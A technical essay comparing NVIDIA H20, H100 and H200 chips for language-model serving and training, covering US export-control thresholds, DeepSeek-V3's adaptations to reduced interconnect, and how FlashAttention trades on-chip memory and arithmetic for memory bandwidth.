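In the GPT-3 comparison, NVIDIA used a batch size of 64 on the H100s and 128 on the H200s. Eight H100s appear to have enough memory for 128 of these short requests, even with 16-bit weights, so some of the 1.6x gain may come from the choice of batch size rather than the larger memory.

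### Less arithmetic: from H100 to H20

For a single user, the H20 decodes 19 per cent faster than the H100, which matches its advantage in bandwidth, but its prefill takes 6.7 times as long. A request with an 8,192-token prompt and a 500-token answer takes 13.2 seconds on an H20, 11.5 on an H100 and 8.2 on an H200. With the same prompt, the H20 finishes before the H100 if the answer is longer than about 1,000 tokens, because its prefill takes 3.5 seconds longer but it generates each token 3.5 milliseconds faster.

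With large batches, whether H20s or H100s produce more depends on the length of the requests. Eight H20s produce 22 per cent more than eight H100s when requests are 8,192 tokens long, but 77 per cent less when they are 1,000 tokens long, because thousands of the short requests fit in memory and together need more arithmetic than the H20s can supply. When memory is full, arithmetic limits eight H20s if requests are shorter than about 5,800 tokens.

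LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, has published measurements for DeepSeek models on the H20 and the H100. With 4,096-token prompts, each node of eight H20s processed 16,500 input tokens and generated 5,700 output tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for a node of eight H100s with 2,000-token prompts. The comparison is rough because the prompt lengths differ and the H100 system had 96 chips, while the H20 configuration that Liu describes has 16.

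In prefill, the H20 node reached 32 per cent of the H100 node's speed with 15 per cent of the H100 node's peak arithmetic speed. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, the H20s achieved about 52 per cent of their 8-bit peak and the H100s about 24 per cent. Slower arithmetic units are easier to keep busy, which partly makes up for the H20's lower peak. Liu's model instead assumes 50 per cent utilisation for both chips, so it predicts 256 milliseconds for an 8,192-token prompt on 16 H20s and about 38 milliseconds on H100s.

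Decode on the H20 node was only 26 per cent as fast, even though the H20 has more memory bandwidth. The longer prompts and smaller system explain some of this, but the H20's slower arithmetic probably does too. In Liu's model, each step of decoding 64 requests on 16 H20s takes about 15 milliseconds of memory traffic and 3 of arithmetic, if each chip handles attention for its own requests. Scaling up to 644 requests, the most that fit in memory, gives about 20 milliseconds of memory traffic and 30 of arithmetic. The H20's slower arithmetic therefore slows decoding only a little at moderate batch sizes but a lot at the largest ones.

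The H20 does best with a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second on one node of H20s, using the version with 141 gigabytes of memory per chip. It cites 384 tokens per second, only 1.42 times as fast, for the B300, the flagship of NVIDIA's next generation. The team had tuned its software specifically for this workload.

The training estimates come from modelling. Training, like prefill, spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications, so at equal utilisation a run would need 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s. If the H20's better utilisation in prefill carried over to training, the factor could be closer to 3. Each H20 has the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth as an H100, which is 6.7 times as much per FLOP, but a run spread over more chips has more data to exchange between them. The H200 should train at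 about the same speed as the H100, except in steps limited by memory bandwidth.

### How strongly output responds to each input

The formulas give the percentage increase in output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. These values are for Llama 3 70B with 8,192-token requests, unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Workload | Hardware | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
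| Prefill | any of the three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decode, one request | any of the three | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole request, 500-token answer | H100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Whole request, 500-token answer | H20 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Decode, memory full | one H100 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Decode, memory full | one H20 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Decode, memory full | one H200 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decode, memory full | eight H100s | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
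| Decode, memory full, 1,000-token requests | eight H20s | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Measured speed can respond much less to bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters decoding for one user on four NVIDIA GPUs. The slowest, the L4, reached about 81 per cent of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27 per cent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was about 3.7 times as fast, or roughly 0.5 per cent more speed for each 1 per cent more bandwidth. The paper attributes this to the time the host processor takes to launch each operation, which faster memory doesn't shorten. The GPUs also differ in other ways, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of bandwidth.

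Fixed overheads also appear in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026), where the roofline's predicted decode times on H100s were off by 35 to 47 per cent. The roofline still correctly predicted the best way to divide eight H100s between prefill and decode in all six cases tested. It seems more reliable for ranking configurations than for predicting their speed.

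These responses measure how much output an extra unit of one input adds. They don't measure σ, which is how readily one input can replace another. In the formula for decode with full memory, σ between bandwidth and capacity is 1/2 for both one H100 and eight, but the response to capacity is 7 for one chip and 0.12 for eight. A large response means that an input is scarce at the current mix. Estimating σ would require seeing how the responses change as the mix changes, with everything else held fixed. The formula gives one such change, a fall in the capacity response from 7 on the H100 to 1 on the H200. We can't measure this change by comparing the chips themselves, because the H200 has more bandwidth as well as more capacity.

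### Export rules that count more than arithmetic

US export controls first limited the speed of chips' arithmetic and of the links between them. Somala's policy essay *Ban the H20* describes how NVIDIA responded with the H800, an H100 with slower NVLink that remained legal to sell to China until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. The new rules limited total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. At 8 bits, TPP is 15,832 for the H100 and H200 and 2,368 for the H20.

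Guru3D reports a TPP threshold of 4,800. The H20 is well below that, and the density limit helps explain why NVIDIA cut its compute so far. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) describes the new chips as right at the limits on both TPP and density. Neither measure counted memory, so NVIDIA could give the H20 more bandwidth than the H100.

In mid-April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China, and NVIDIA wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. The administration later said it would grant licences. The H20 already complied with the limits on TPP and density, so after the block those limits no longer determined which chips NVIDIA could sell freely.

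The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, includes a memory-bandwidth threshold. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now reviews chip exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously it presumed that it would deny these exports, and it still does for chips over either limit. The rule loosens policy for chips such as the H200, which has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

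Limiting both arithmetic and memory bandwidth makes sense if they are complements, because some workloads run short of one and some of the other. A ceiling on arithmetic alone would restrain training and prefill but allow a chip with very fast memory for decode. Exporters must also report a chip's interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in its package, but the rule limits neither. The eight-chip calculation suggests that the lack of a capacity limit matters little for buyers who pool many chips. The definition of DRAM bandwidth may leave a gap, because it excludes memory that a chip reaches over its interconnect if that traffic already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A designer could in principle move some memory traffic to the interconnect.

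The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of the total shipped to US customers. The certification that exporters sign measures both amounts in total processing performance (TPP). Total memory bandwidth would be a closer measure of what the buyer gains for decode.

### Is the H20 a strong chip?

Somala argues that reasoning models and AI agents are shifting demand from training to inference. He reports that the H20 has 20 per cent higher peak tokens per second than the H100 and 25 per cent lower latency at small batch sizes. Patel and his co-authors had also reported that one of the China chips was more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. The H20 has about 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100, which alone would reduce latency by only about 16 per cent, so bandwidth does not fully explain the 25 per cent Somala reports. The H20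 also draws at most 400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

Tom's Hardware takes the opposite view, that the H20's weak arithmetic prevents Chinese companies from developing AI comparable to American models. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, calls the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20. That is roughly their ratio in arithmetic performance, but the H200 has only 20 per cent more bandwidth. IFP itself says that arithmetic matters most for training and bandwidth for inference, so a single ratio hides the distinction the dispute depends on.

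Somala notes that short and medium-length requests become increasingly compute-bound with DeepSeek's MLA, which shrinks the KV cache by over 90 per cent. This complicates his case because the H20 is weakest on those requests, and the LMSYS measurements are consistent with that weakness. His argument is strongest for long contexts and long answers, which are common in reasoning and agent workloads.

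How much the H20 adds also depends on which other chips its owner has. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) tested a cluster that ran attention on H20s, for their bandwidth, and the experts of mixture-of-experts models on L40S chips, for their cheap arithmetic. A Chinese operator might similarly run prefill on Huawei's Ascend 910C and decode on H20s. Tom's Hardware lists the 910C at 780 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, while the H20 has 148 teraFLOP/s but 25 per cent more bandwidth than the 910C. The operator would have to transfer KV caches between two vendors' systems, and IFP describes the software on Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix.

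## DeepSeek-V3: training with reduced interconnect

The H20's arithmetic was too slow for some work. Its predecessor on the Chinese market, the H800, matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on H800s in 2024 and published a detailed account of how it dealt with the slower links. DeepSeek could change the model as well as the software, so this case involves more than running the same program on different chips.

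*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. The export threshold for chip-to-chip links was 600 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware, and NVIDIA had already cut the A100's links from 600 to 400 to make a Chinese version. NVIDIA declined to disclose how the H800 differed from the H100, and Data Center Dynamics had earlier put the H800's links at around 300.

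These NVLink figures are totals for both directions. In each direction, the H800 has 200 gigabytes per second, of which programs can use about 160. NVLink connects the eight GPUs within one server, or node. Between nodes, each GPU has its own InfiniBand network card, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. These links were no slower than usual, since NVIDIA tested its own H100 clusters with the same generation of InfiniBand.

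The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took just under two months and used 2.664 million GPU-hours. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

### Why the model needs fast links

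DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Of its 61 layers, 58 each spread 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes. In each of those layers, every token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its eight chosen experts (the dispatch), and the results have to come back (the combine).

The GPUs send each token to an expert as a vector of 7,168 numbers, using one byte per number, and return the result at two bytes per number. Processing one token in one expert moves 21.5 kilobytes and takes 88 million FLOP, or 4,096 FLOP per byte. The H800's peak 8-bit speed divided by its InfiniBand bandwidth is about 39,600 FLOP per byte. If the GPUs sent the token separately to each expert over InfiniBand, the links would be almost ten times too slow for the experts to run at peak speed.

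The real gap was smaller because GPUs run below peak and also compute attention. The technical report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. Without further changes, the GPUs would have been idle about half the time while data moved over the network.

### What DeepSeek changed

| Change | Saves | Spends |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | NVLink bandwidth | Memory capacity |
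| Recomputing intermediate results | Memory capacity | Arithmetic |
| Each token goes to at most four nodes | InfiniBand bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth, free choice of experts |
| 20 of 132 processor cores handle messages | Idle time on both links | Arithmetic |
| Communication overlaps with computation | Waiting time | Memory capacity |
| 8-bit arithmetic and messages | All four inputs | Numerical precision |

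In training, Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs, because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. Instead, they divided the layers among 16 groups of GPUs (pipeline parallelism) and spread each layer's experts across GPUs. Each GPU then had to hold whole attention matrices and more intermediate results. To save memory, they discarded some of those results and recomputed them when needed, which the technical report calls a minor overhead.

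The limit on routing reduces InfiniBand traffic. DeepSeek placed 32 of each layer's experts on each node and allowed a token to use experts on at most four nodes. The sending GPU transmits the token once to each of those nodes, and the receiving GPU forwards it over NVLink to the other GPUs there that hold the token's experts. Without the limit, a token with experts on eight different nodes would require eight InfiniBand transfers, so the limit halves the worst case. The average saving is smaller, because a router that picked experts at random would send each token to about 5.3 nodes. Reducing that to four would cut traffic by about a quarter, in addition to what forwarding over NVLink saves.

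NVLink can deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to bring it to the node. Each token uses eight experts across four nodes, an average of two per node, so even the reduced NVLink had capacity to spare. According to the technical report, each token could have used up to 13 experts without increasing communication time.

However, forwarding messages takes up processor cores. The H800 has 132 of them (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors), and during training DeepSeek set aside 20, or 15 per cent, for communication, which left the tensor cores in those 20 idle. DeepSeek's engineers wrote part of the communication software in PTX, a low-level instruction language for NVIDIA's GPUs, partly to reduce its interference with the other cores.

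DeepSeek developed a schedule called DualPipe to hide the communication time. It feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another, so the GPU computes on one batch while the other's tokens are travelling. DualPipe requires a second copy of the model's parameters and about 6 per cent more peak memory for intermediate results.

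DualPipe overlaps computation and communication, so a step takes as long as the longer of the two rather than their sum. Suppose each takes one unit of time, so that a step takes 2 units without overlap. With overlap, and with 15 per cent of the cores given over to communication, the step takes about 1.18 units, which makes it 1.7 times as fast. Overlap also lowers σ from 1/2 towards 0, so speeding up one part does less to make up for slowness in the other. In this example, faster links alone would not shorten the overlapped step, and faster arithmetic alone could shorten it only from 1.18 units to 1.

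The change to 8-bit numbers reduced the need for compute, memory and interconnect, rather than trading one for another. It doubled the peak speed of the matrix multiplications and halved the dispatch traffic. The combine stayed at 16 bits for accuracy, so total traffic fell by a quarter. The H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits when they add up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. To limit this, the software moved partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 elements. On two smaller models trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of 16-bit training.

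Zhao and colleagues tried to save link bandwidth through extra computation but abandoned the attempt. They designed a logarithmic number format, LogFMT, which was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats at the same size and could have shrunk the combine messages. However, the GPU is slow at logarithms and exponentials, so encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication. A high FLOP/s figure mostly reflects matrix multiplication, and compressing messages needs other operations.

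### Latent attention and the KV cache

DeepSeek-V3's latent attention (MLA) addresses a different shortage, that of memory when serving the model. For each token and layer, the model caches one vector of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 attention heads, and another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. At 16 bits per number, one token takes up

(512 + 64) × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes

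Zhao and colleagues compare this with two dense models whose heads share keys and values in groups:

| Model | Parameters | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 516 KB |

An 8,192-token request therefore needs about 0.6 gigabytes of cache, compared with 2.7 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B, which uses as much cache per token as Qwen.

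One drawback of MLA's compression is that it requires more arithmetic. Serving software can avoid rebuilding every key and value at each decode step by having all the heads work directly on the compressed vector. Based on the model's dimensions, this takes 3.4 times as many multiplications per cached token as ordinary attention with heads of the same size. But all 128 heads use each byte the chip reads, so attention performs about 240 FLOP per byte, compared with 8 for Llama 3 70B. That is close to the 295 FLOP per byte at which an H100's compute and memory bandwidth are balanced. Arithmetic does replace memory here, but only because DeepSeek built the compression into the model before training it.

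### What the training run achieved

Zhao and colleagues measured 385 teraFLOP/s per GPU in training, or 38.9 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. Counting attention arithmetic that the model could skip raises this to 43.7 per cent. The lower figure agrees with the technical report, whose 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, at 250 gigaFLOP per token, imply 386 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

Both percentages overstate utilisation, because most multiplications used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was 19 per cent. The fairest figure is between 19 and 39 per cent, because attention and a few other operations stayed at higher precision. Pipeline gaps, when GPUs had no batch to work on, took up about a tenth of each training step.

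DeepSeek's workarounds took up 15 per cent of the cores, plus the compute used for recomputation. DeepSeek also wrote its own training framework from scratch. The cost of that engineering is unknown, and the $5.6 million excludes it. It is lower for later developers because DeepSeek released its communication library, DeepEP, as open source.

It is also unclear how much the routing limit hurts the model's performance. The limit can keep a token from the experts that the router would otherwise have chosen. DeepSeek tested the routing on smaller models before the main run, but the technical report's ablation studies, which remove one feature at a time to measure its effect, do not cover it.

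### Substitution, or a different program?

DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence that programs can be redesigned than that compute can easily substitute for interconnect. Giving up arithmetic capacity did little to reduce the number of bytes that crossed the links. The 20 communication cores kept the existing links busy, and the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that 20 are enough to use the links' full bandwidth, so adding more would not help. The routing limit, the forwarding and the 8-bit messages reduced traffic by changing what the program requires, and engineers cannot repeat such changes indefinitely. In the idealised example above, halving the link speed again would make the same program take about 1.7 times as long, unless DeepSeek found another way to send less data.

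There is no matching run on H100s, so nobody can say how much the H800's slower NVLink lengthened training. Two pieces of evidence suggest the effect was small. First, NVLink had spare capacity in the final design, while InfiniBand, which the export rules had not slowed, was the tighter limit. Second, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists the best settings found for training DeepSeek-V3 with NVIDIA's own software, and the settings for H100s still include DeepEP, recomputation and overlapped communication, even though H100s have full-speed NVLink. Much of what looks like a response to export controls is therefore useful on an unrestricted cluster too.

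A team with H100s might still have designed a different model, perhaps with tensor parallelism and no routing limit, and comparing running times would miss any difference in model quality. People also know about DeepSeek because it succeeded. Other teams with H800s may have adapted less well and published nothing.

### The hardware DeepSeek asked for

Both papers make requests to chip makers, and most of them concern moving data:

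- **Communication hardware.** A separate processor should forward, copy and add up messages, so that the GPU's cores can return to arithmetic. It should also treat NVLink and InfiniBand as one network.
- **Latency.** Zhao and colleagues want faster switches and signalling, because delays of a few microseconds matter when a whole exchange takes about 120.
- **Compression.** Network hardware that encodes and decodes messages would make formats like LogFMT practical.
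- **Memory.** They suggest stacking DRAM directly on the processor, for more bandwidth and less delay.
- **Arithmetic.** The technical report asks for more precise addition of 8-bit products, and for conversion to 8 bits while data is on its way from memory, which would avoid extra trips to HBM.

The arithmetic requests are about precision and wasted data movement, and the papers hardly mention peak FLOP/s. This is good evidence of which resources DeepSeek still found scarce, although engineers who had just spent months on communication software would have the most to say about communication.

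The shortage is clearer in serving. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if communication were the only limit, InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second would cap decode at 67 tokens per second for each user. The cap would be about 1,200 on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs by NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. They stress that the second figure is theoretical. It leaves out latency, which they measured at 3.3 microseconds for a small NVLink message on their own machines. Adding that to both the dispatch and the combine would roughly halve the 1,200.

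### DeepSeek's 2026 models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next generation, which drops the limit on how many nodes a token can reach. Its software splits the experts into small groups, called waves, and computes on one wave while the next wave's tokens arrive. In general use, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong versions that don't combine computation and communication in this way. DeepSeek tested the method on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips.

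For the larger V4 model, communication stays hidden behind computation as long as the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second is at most 6,144 times its link bandwidth in bytes per second. *DeepSeek-V4* says that once bandwidth is high enough to meet this condition, adding more brings diminishing returns, and it advises chip makers to aim for this balance. This advice is consistent with the Leontief rule.

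Applied to the chips in this comparison, the rule gives the following results at peak 8-bit speed, counting NVLink in one direction:

| | Bandwidth needed | NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 322 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H100 | 322 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Rubin, as first listed | 2,850 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Rubin, as listed now | 2,850 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |

If all the experts were within reach of NVLink, the H100 could hide the communication while running at peak arithmetic speed but the H800 could not, so the export cut would matter for this model. Rubin could not do so either, because its arithmetic has grown faster than its links. It could hide the communication only while running below about 63 per cent of its peak at the NVLink speed NVIDIA first listed, or 53 per cent at the lower speed it lists now. Real programs often run that far below peak, so the shortfall may not matter in practice.

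*DeepSeek-V4* still asks chip makers for faster signalling between GPUs, but it now also asks for more power headroom. Software that keeps arithmetic, memory and network busy at the same time draws so much power that the chip has to slow down. All three need power, so overlapping them well makes it scarcer.

DeepSeek has also kept shrinking the KV cache. At a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 per cent of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token. It merges the entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, reads only the most relevant entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shrinks the cache further by reusing entries across layers and storing the main cache in 4-bit numbers.

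DeepSeek's hardware is changing too. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports Huawei's statement that its chips were used for part of V4's training. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe DeepSeek's release of Huawei versions of DeepEP and its other libraries on 30 September, and say that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. If so, DeepSeek is no longer short mainly of interconnect, and rebalancing the inputs on each chip can make up for only part of the shortage.

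## FlashAttention and other methods that spend one input to save another

DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic on their links by redesigning the model and its software, one change at a time. Mathematicians have worked out how much this kind of redesign can reduce traffic for a few computations. Matrix multiplication is the most important because it makes up most of a language model's arithmetic.

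### Matrix multiplication and the square root of on-chip memory

Suppose a chip has to multiply two N × N matrices that sit in main memory, and has room for M numbers in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. Each of the N² results is a sum of N products, so the job takes 2N³ FLOP. A naive program would fetch two numbers from main memory for every multiplication. A better one computes the results in square blocks, or tiles, of √M rows and √M columns, so that the running totals for one tile fill the on-chip memory. For each tile, the chip

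- reads √M rows of the first matrix and √M columns of the second, which is 2N√M numbers, and
- performs 2NM FLOP, because the tile has M results.

That comes to √M FLOP per number read. (The chip reads the rows and columns a few numbers at a time, so they take up little on-chip memory.) With N²/M tiles, the total traffic is 2N³/√M, so quadrupling the on-chip memory halves the traffic.

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved that multiplying two N×N matrices the ordinary way, with room for M numbers on the chip, needs traffic of at least the order of N³/√M. Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) later found an order of operations whose traffic is within 0.03 per cent of the minimum for 10 megabytes of on-chip memory. The 1981 proof treats a program as a game in which red pebbles mark numbers on the chip and blue pebbles mark numbers in main memory, and only moves between the two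 count as traffic. Under the rules as Saha and Ye (2024) restate them in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, the player can compute and recompute numbers without adding to the traffic, so even unlimited extra arithmetic cannot push the traffic below this limit.

If F is the chip's peak FLOP/s and β is its memory bandwidth in numbers per second, the arithmetic takes 2N³/F seconds and the memory traffic takes 2N³/(β√M). With full overlap,

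matrix multiplications per second = min(F, β√M) / 2N³

The term β√M is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which inputs are each raised to a fixed power and then multiplied together. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. If the price of bandwidth doubles relative to that of on-chip memory, a cost-minimising designer uses half as much bandwidth per unit of on-chip memory, and the budget shares stay the same (here two thirds for bandwidth and one third for on-chip memory). Bandwidth and on-chip memory therefore substitute for each other more easily than in any fixed program, where σ is at most 1/2. Neither can replace arithmetic, though. More arithmetic doesn't help while β√M is below F, and once β√M exceeds F, only more arithmetic does.

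For an H100 with 16-bit numbers, β is 1.675 trillion numbers per second and F is 989 teraFLOP/s, so √M has to be about 590. A tile with sides of that length has about 350,000 running totals, which take up 1.4 megabytes at 32 bits each. GPUs have much more on-chip memory than that, which is why large matrix multiplications are usually compute-bound.

### Kung's rule for keeping a chip balanced

In 1986, Kung, in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, asked what happens as arithmetic gets faster. If FLOP/s outgrow bandwidth by a factor α, how much more on-chip memory does a balanced chip need to stay balanced? For matrix multiplication the answer is α², because the memory counts only through its square root. Other computations are more demanding:

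| Computation | New memory requirement | Example: M = 1,000, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | α²M | 4,000 |
| Repeated updates on a 3D grid | α³M | 8,000 |
| Fast Fourier transform, sorting | M^α | 1,000,000 |
| Matrix times vector | no amount is enough | – |

α was 4.7 from 2012 to 2022 by Ma and Patterson's figures, so on-chip memory would have had to grow 22-fold to make up the difference. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so 16-bit work needed no extra on-chip memory. For 8-bit arithmetic, α was about 1.5 over the same period, so on-chip memory would have had to grow to 2.4 times its size.

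The last row of the table describes decode for a single user. Multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each number in the matrix once, so keeping those numbers on the chip doesn't help unless the chip can hold the whole matrix from one step to the next. Batching gets around this by turning the vector into a matrix. The √M trade therefore works in training, prefill and large-batch decode, but not in single-user decode, where language models are shortest of bandwidth.

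Kung applied the same reasoning to groups of processors. If p processors are connected in a row and only the two at the ends can reach main memory, each needs p times as much local memory as a single processor would. In a p × p square, the number of outside connections grows with the length of the sides, and for matrix multiplication each processor's memory can stay the same size. The layout of the links can thus replace a lot of memory. Extra memory can also replace some link bandwidth, again at a square-root rate. If 4,096 processors store 16 copies of the matrices instead of one, each processor's traffic falls by a factor of about four.

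### How FlashAttention works

Attention consists of two matrix multiplications with a function called softmax between them. Each token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. The model multiplies the queries by the keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model uses these weights to average the values. For N tokens, the scores form an N × N matrix, which is far larger than the inputs.

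A standard implementation of attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights and reads those back. For 8,192 tokens with d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, these four passes move 537 megabytes per attention head, while the queries, keys, values and results take up only 8.4 megabytes. The computation takes 34 gigaFLOP, or 63 FLOP per byte moved, well below the 295 that an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. A program that moved only the inputs and results would perform about 4,100 FLOP per byte.

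Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, showed how to avoid writing out the large matrix. The obstacle is softmax, which seems to need a token's entire row of scores before it can compute any of the weights. Their program instead works through the keys and values in blocks. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a new block brings scores s and values v, it finds the new maximum m′ and updates the sums:

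ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s − m′) v

Dividing o by ℓ after the last block gives the result. Suppose the first block contains the scores 1 and 2, and the second contains the score 4. After the first block, m is 2 and ℓ is e⁻¹ + 1 ≈ 1.37. The second block raises m to 4, so the program multiplies ℓ by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives about 1.19. Processing all three scores together gives the same sum. FlashAttention is therefore exact, apart from rounding, whereas most earlier attempts to make attention more efficient approximated it.

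The traffic formula follows from the size of the blocks. The keys and values contain about Nd numbers, so they need roughly Nd/M blocks to pass through an on-chip memory of M numbers. For each block the chip reads all the queries, another Nd numbers:

main-memory traffic ∝ (Nd/M) × Nd = N²d²/M

Standard attention moves an amount of data proportional to N². FlashAttention moves less when the on-chip memory M is larger than d². Doubling M halves the traffic, a larger reduction than in matrix multiplication, because the program never has to store the full N × N product. Bandwidth and on-chip memory again trade off with σ = 1, but memory has to grow only by a factor of α instead of Kung's α². The gain ends when the on-chip memory can hold all the keys and values, since the chip still has to read its inputs once. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that traffic still grows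 with the square of the text's length, although it starts from a much lower level.

Training adds a second trade. After running the model forwards, the training program works backwards to find out how to adjust the weights, and for that it needs the attention weights again. Standard programs store them. FlashAttention stores only m and ℓ for each query and recomputes the rest on the chip. Dao and colleagues measured both passes on an A100 for GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, with texts of 1,024 tokens:

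| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.6 gigaFLOP | 75.2 gigaFLOP |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13 per cent more arithmetic than standard attention, moved 89 per cent fewer bytes and ran 5.7 times as fast. The percentages are more reliable than the absolute FLOP counts, which look too low because the matrix products of the forward pass alone come to about 275 gigaFLOP for the stated batch. By the same count, recomputing the scores adds about 137 gigaFLOP, or about 4 FLOP for each byte saved. An A100 can do more than 100 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so the extra arithmetic took far less time than moving those bytes would have.

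Most of the saving came from better use of on-chip memory, which the recomputation made possible in training. The A100 has 192 kilobytes of this memory in each of 108 processor cores, with about ten times the bandwidth of HBM. When Dao and colleagues enlarged the blocks, traffic and running time both fell until the blocks reached 256 keys. Beyond that, traffic kept falling but other parts of the chip limited the speed, as the formula with the minimum predicts.

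FlashAttention sped up the training of whole models less than it sped up attention itself. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common implementations. BERT-large, a language model for which engineers had already tuned a record-setting program, trained 15 per cent faster with texts of 512 tokens.

FlashAttention also does little for decode. With one new token per request, the score matrix shrinks to a single row per head, and nearly all the memory traffic comes from the KV cache, which the chip has to read once per step with or without FlashAttention.

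### From FlashAttention-2 to FlashAttention-4

Once main-memory traffic was no longer the bottleneck, attention still ran well below peak speed. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the cores and cut the arithmetic outside the matrix products. It performed poorly on the H100, so *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) ran softmax and data movement at the same time as the matrix products. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the B200, which belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

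| Program | Chip | Share of peak 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | up to 71% |

The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100, but the on-chip memory bandwidth and the exponential unit in each core did not get faster per clock cycle. Softmax needs an exponential for every score, and the unit produces 16 per clock cycle, while the matrix units perform 8,192 operations. Zadouri and colleagues counted the cycles for one tile of 256 queries and 128 keys. The first column below applies their formula to the H100's matrix speed.

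| Cycles needed | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Exponentials | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| On-chip memory traffic | 1,536 | 1,536 |

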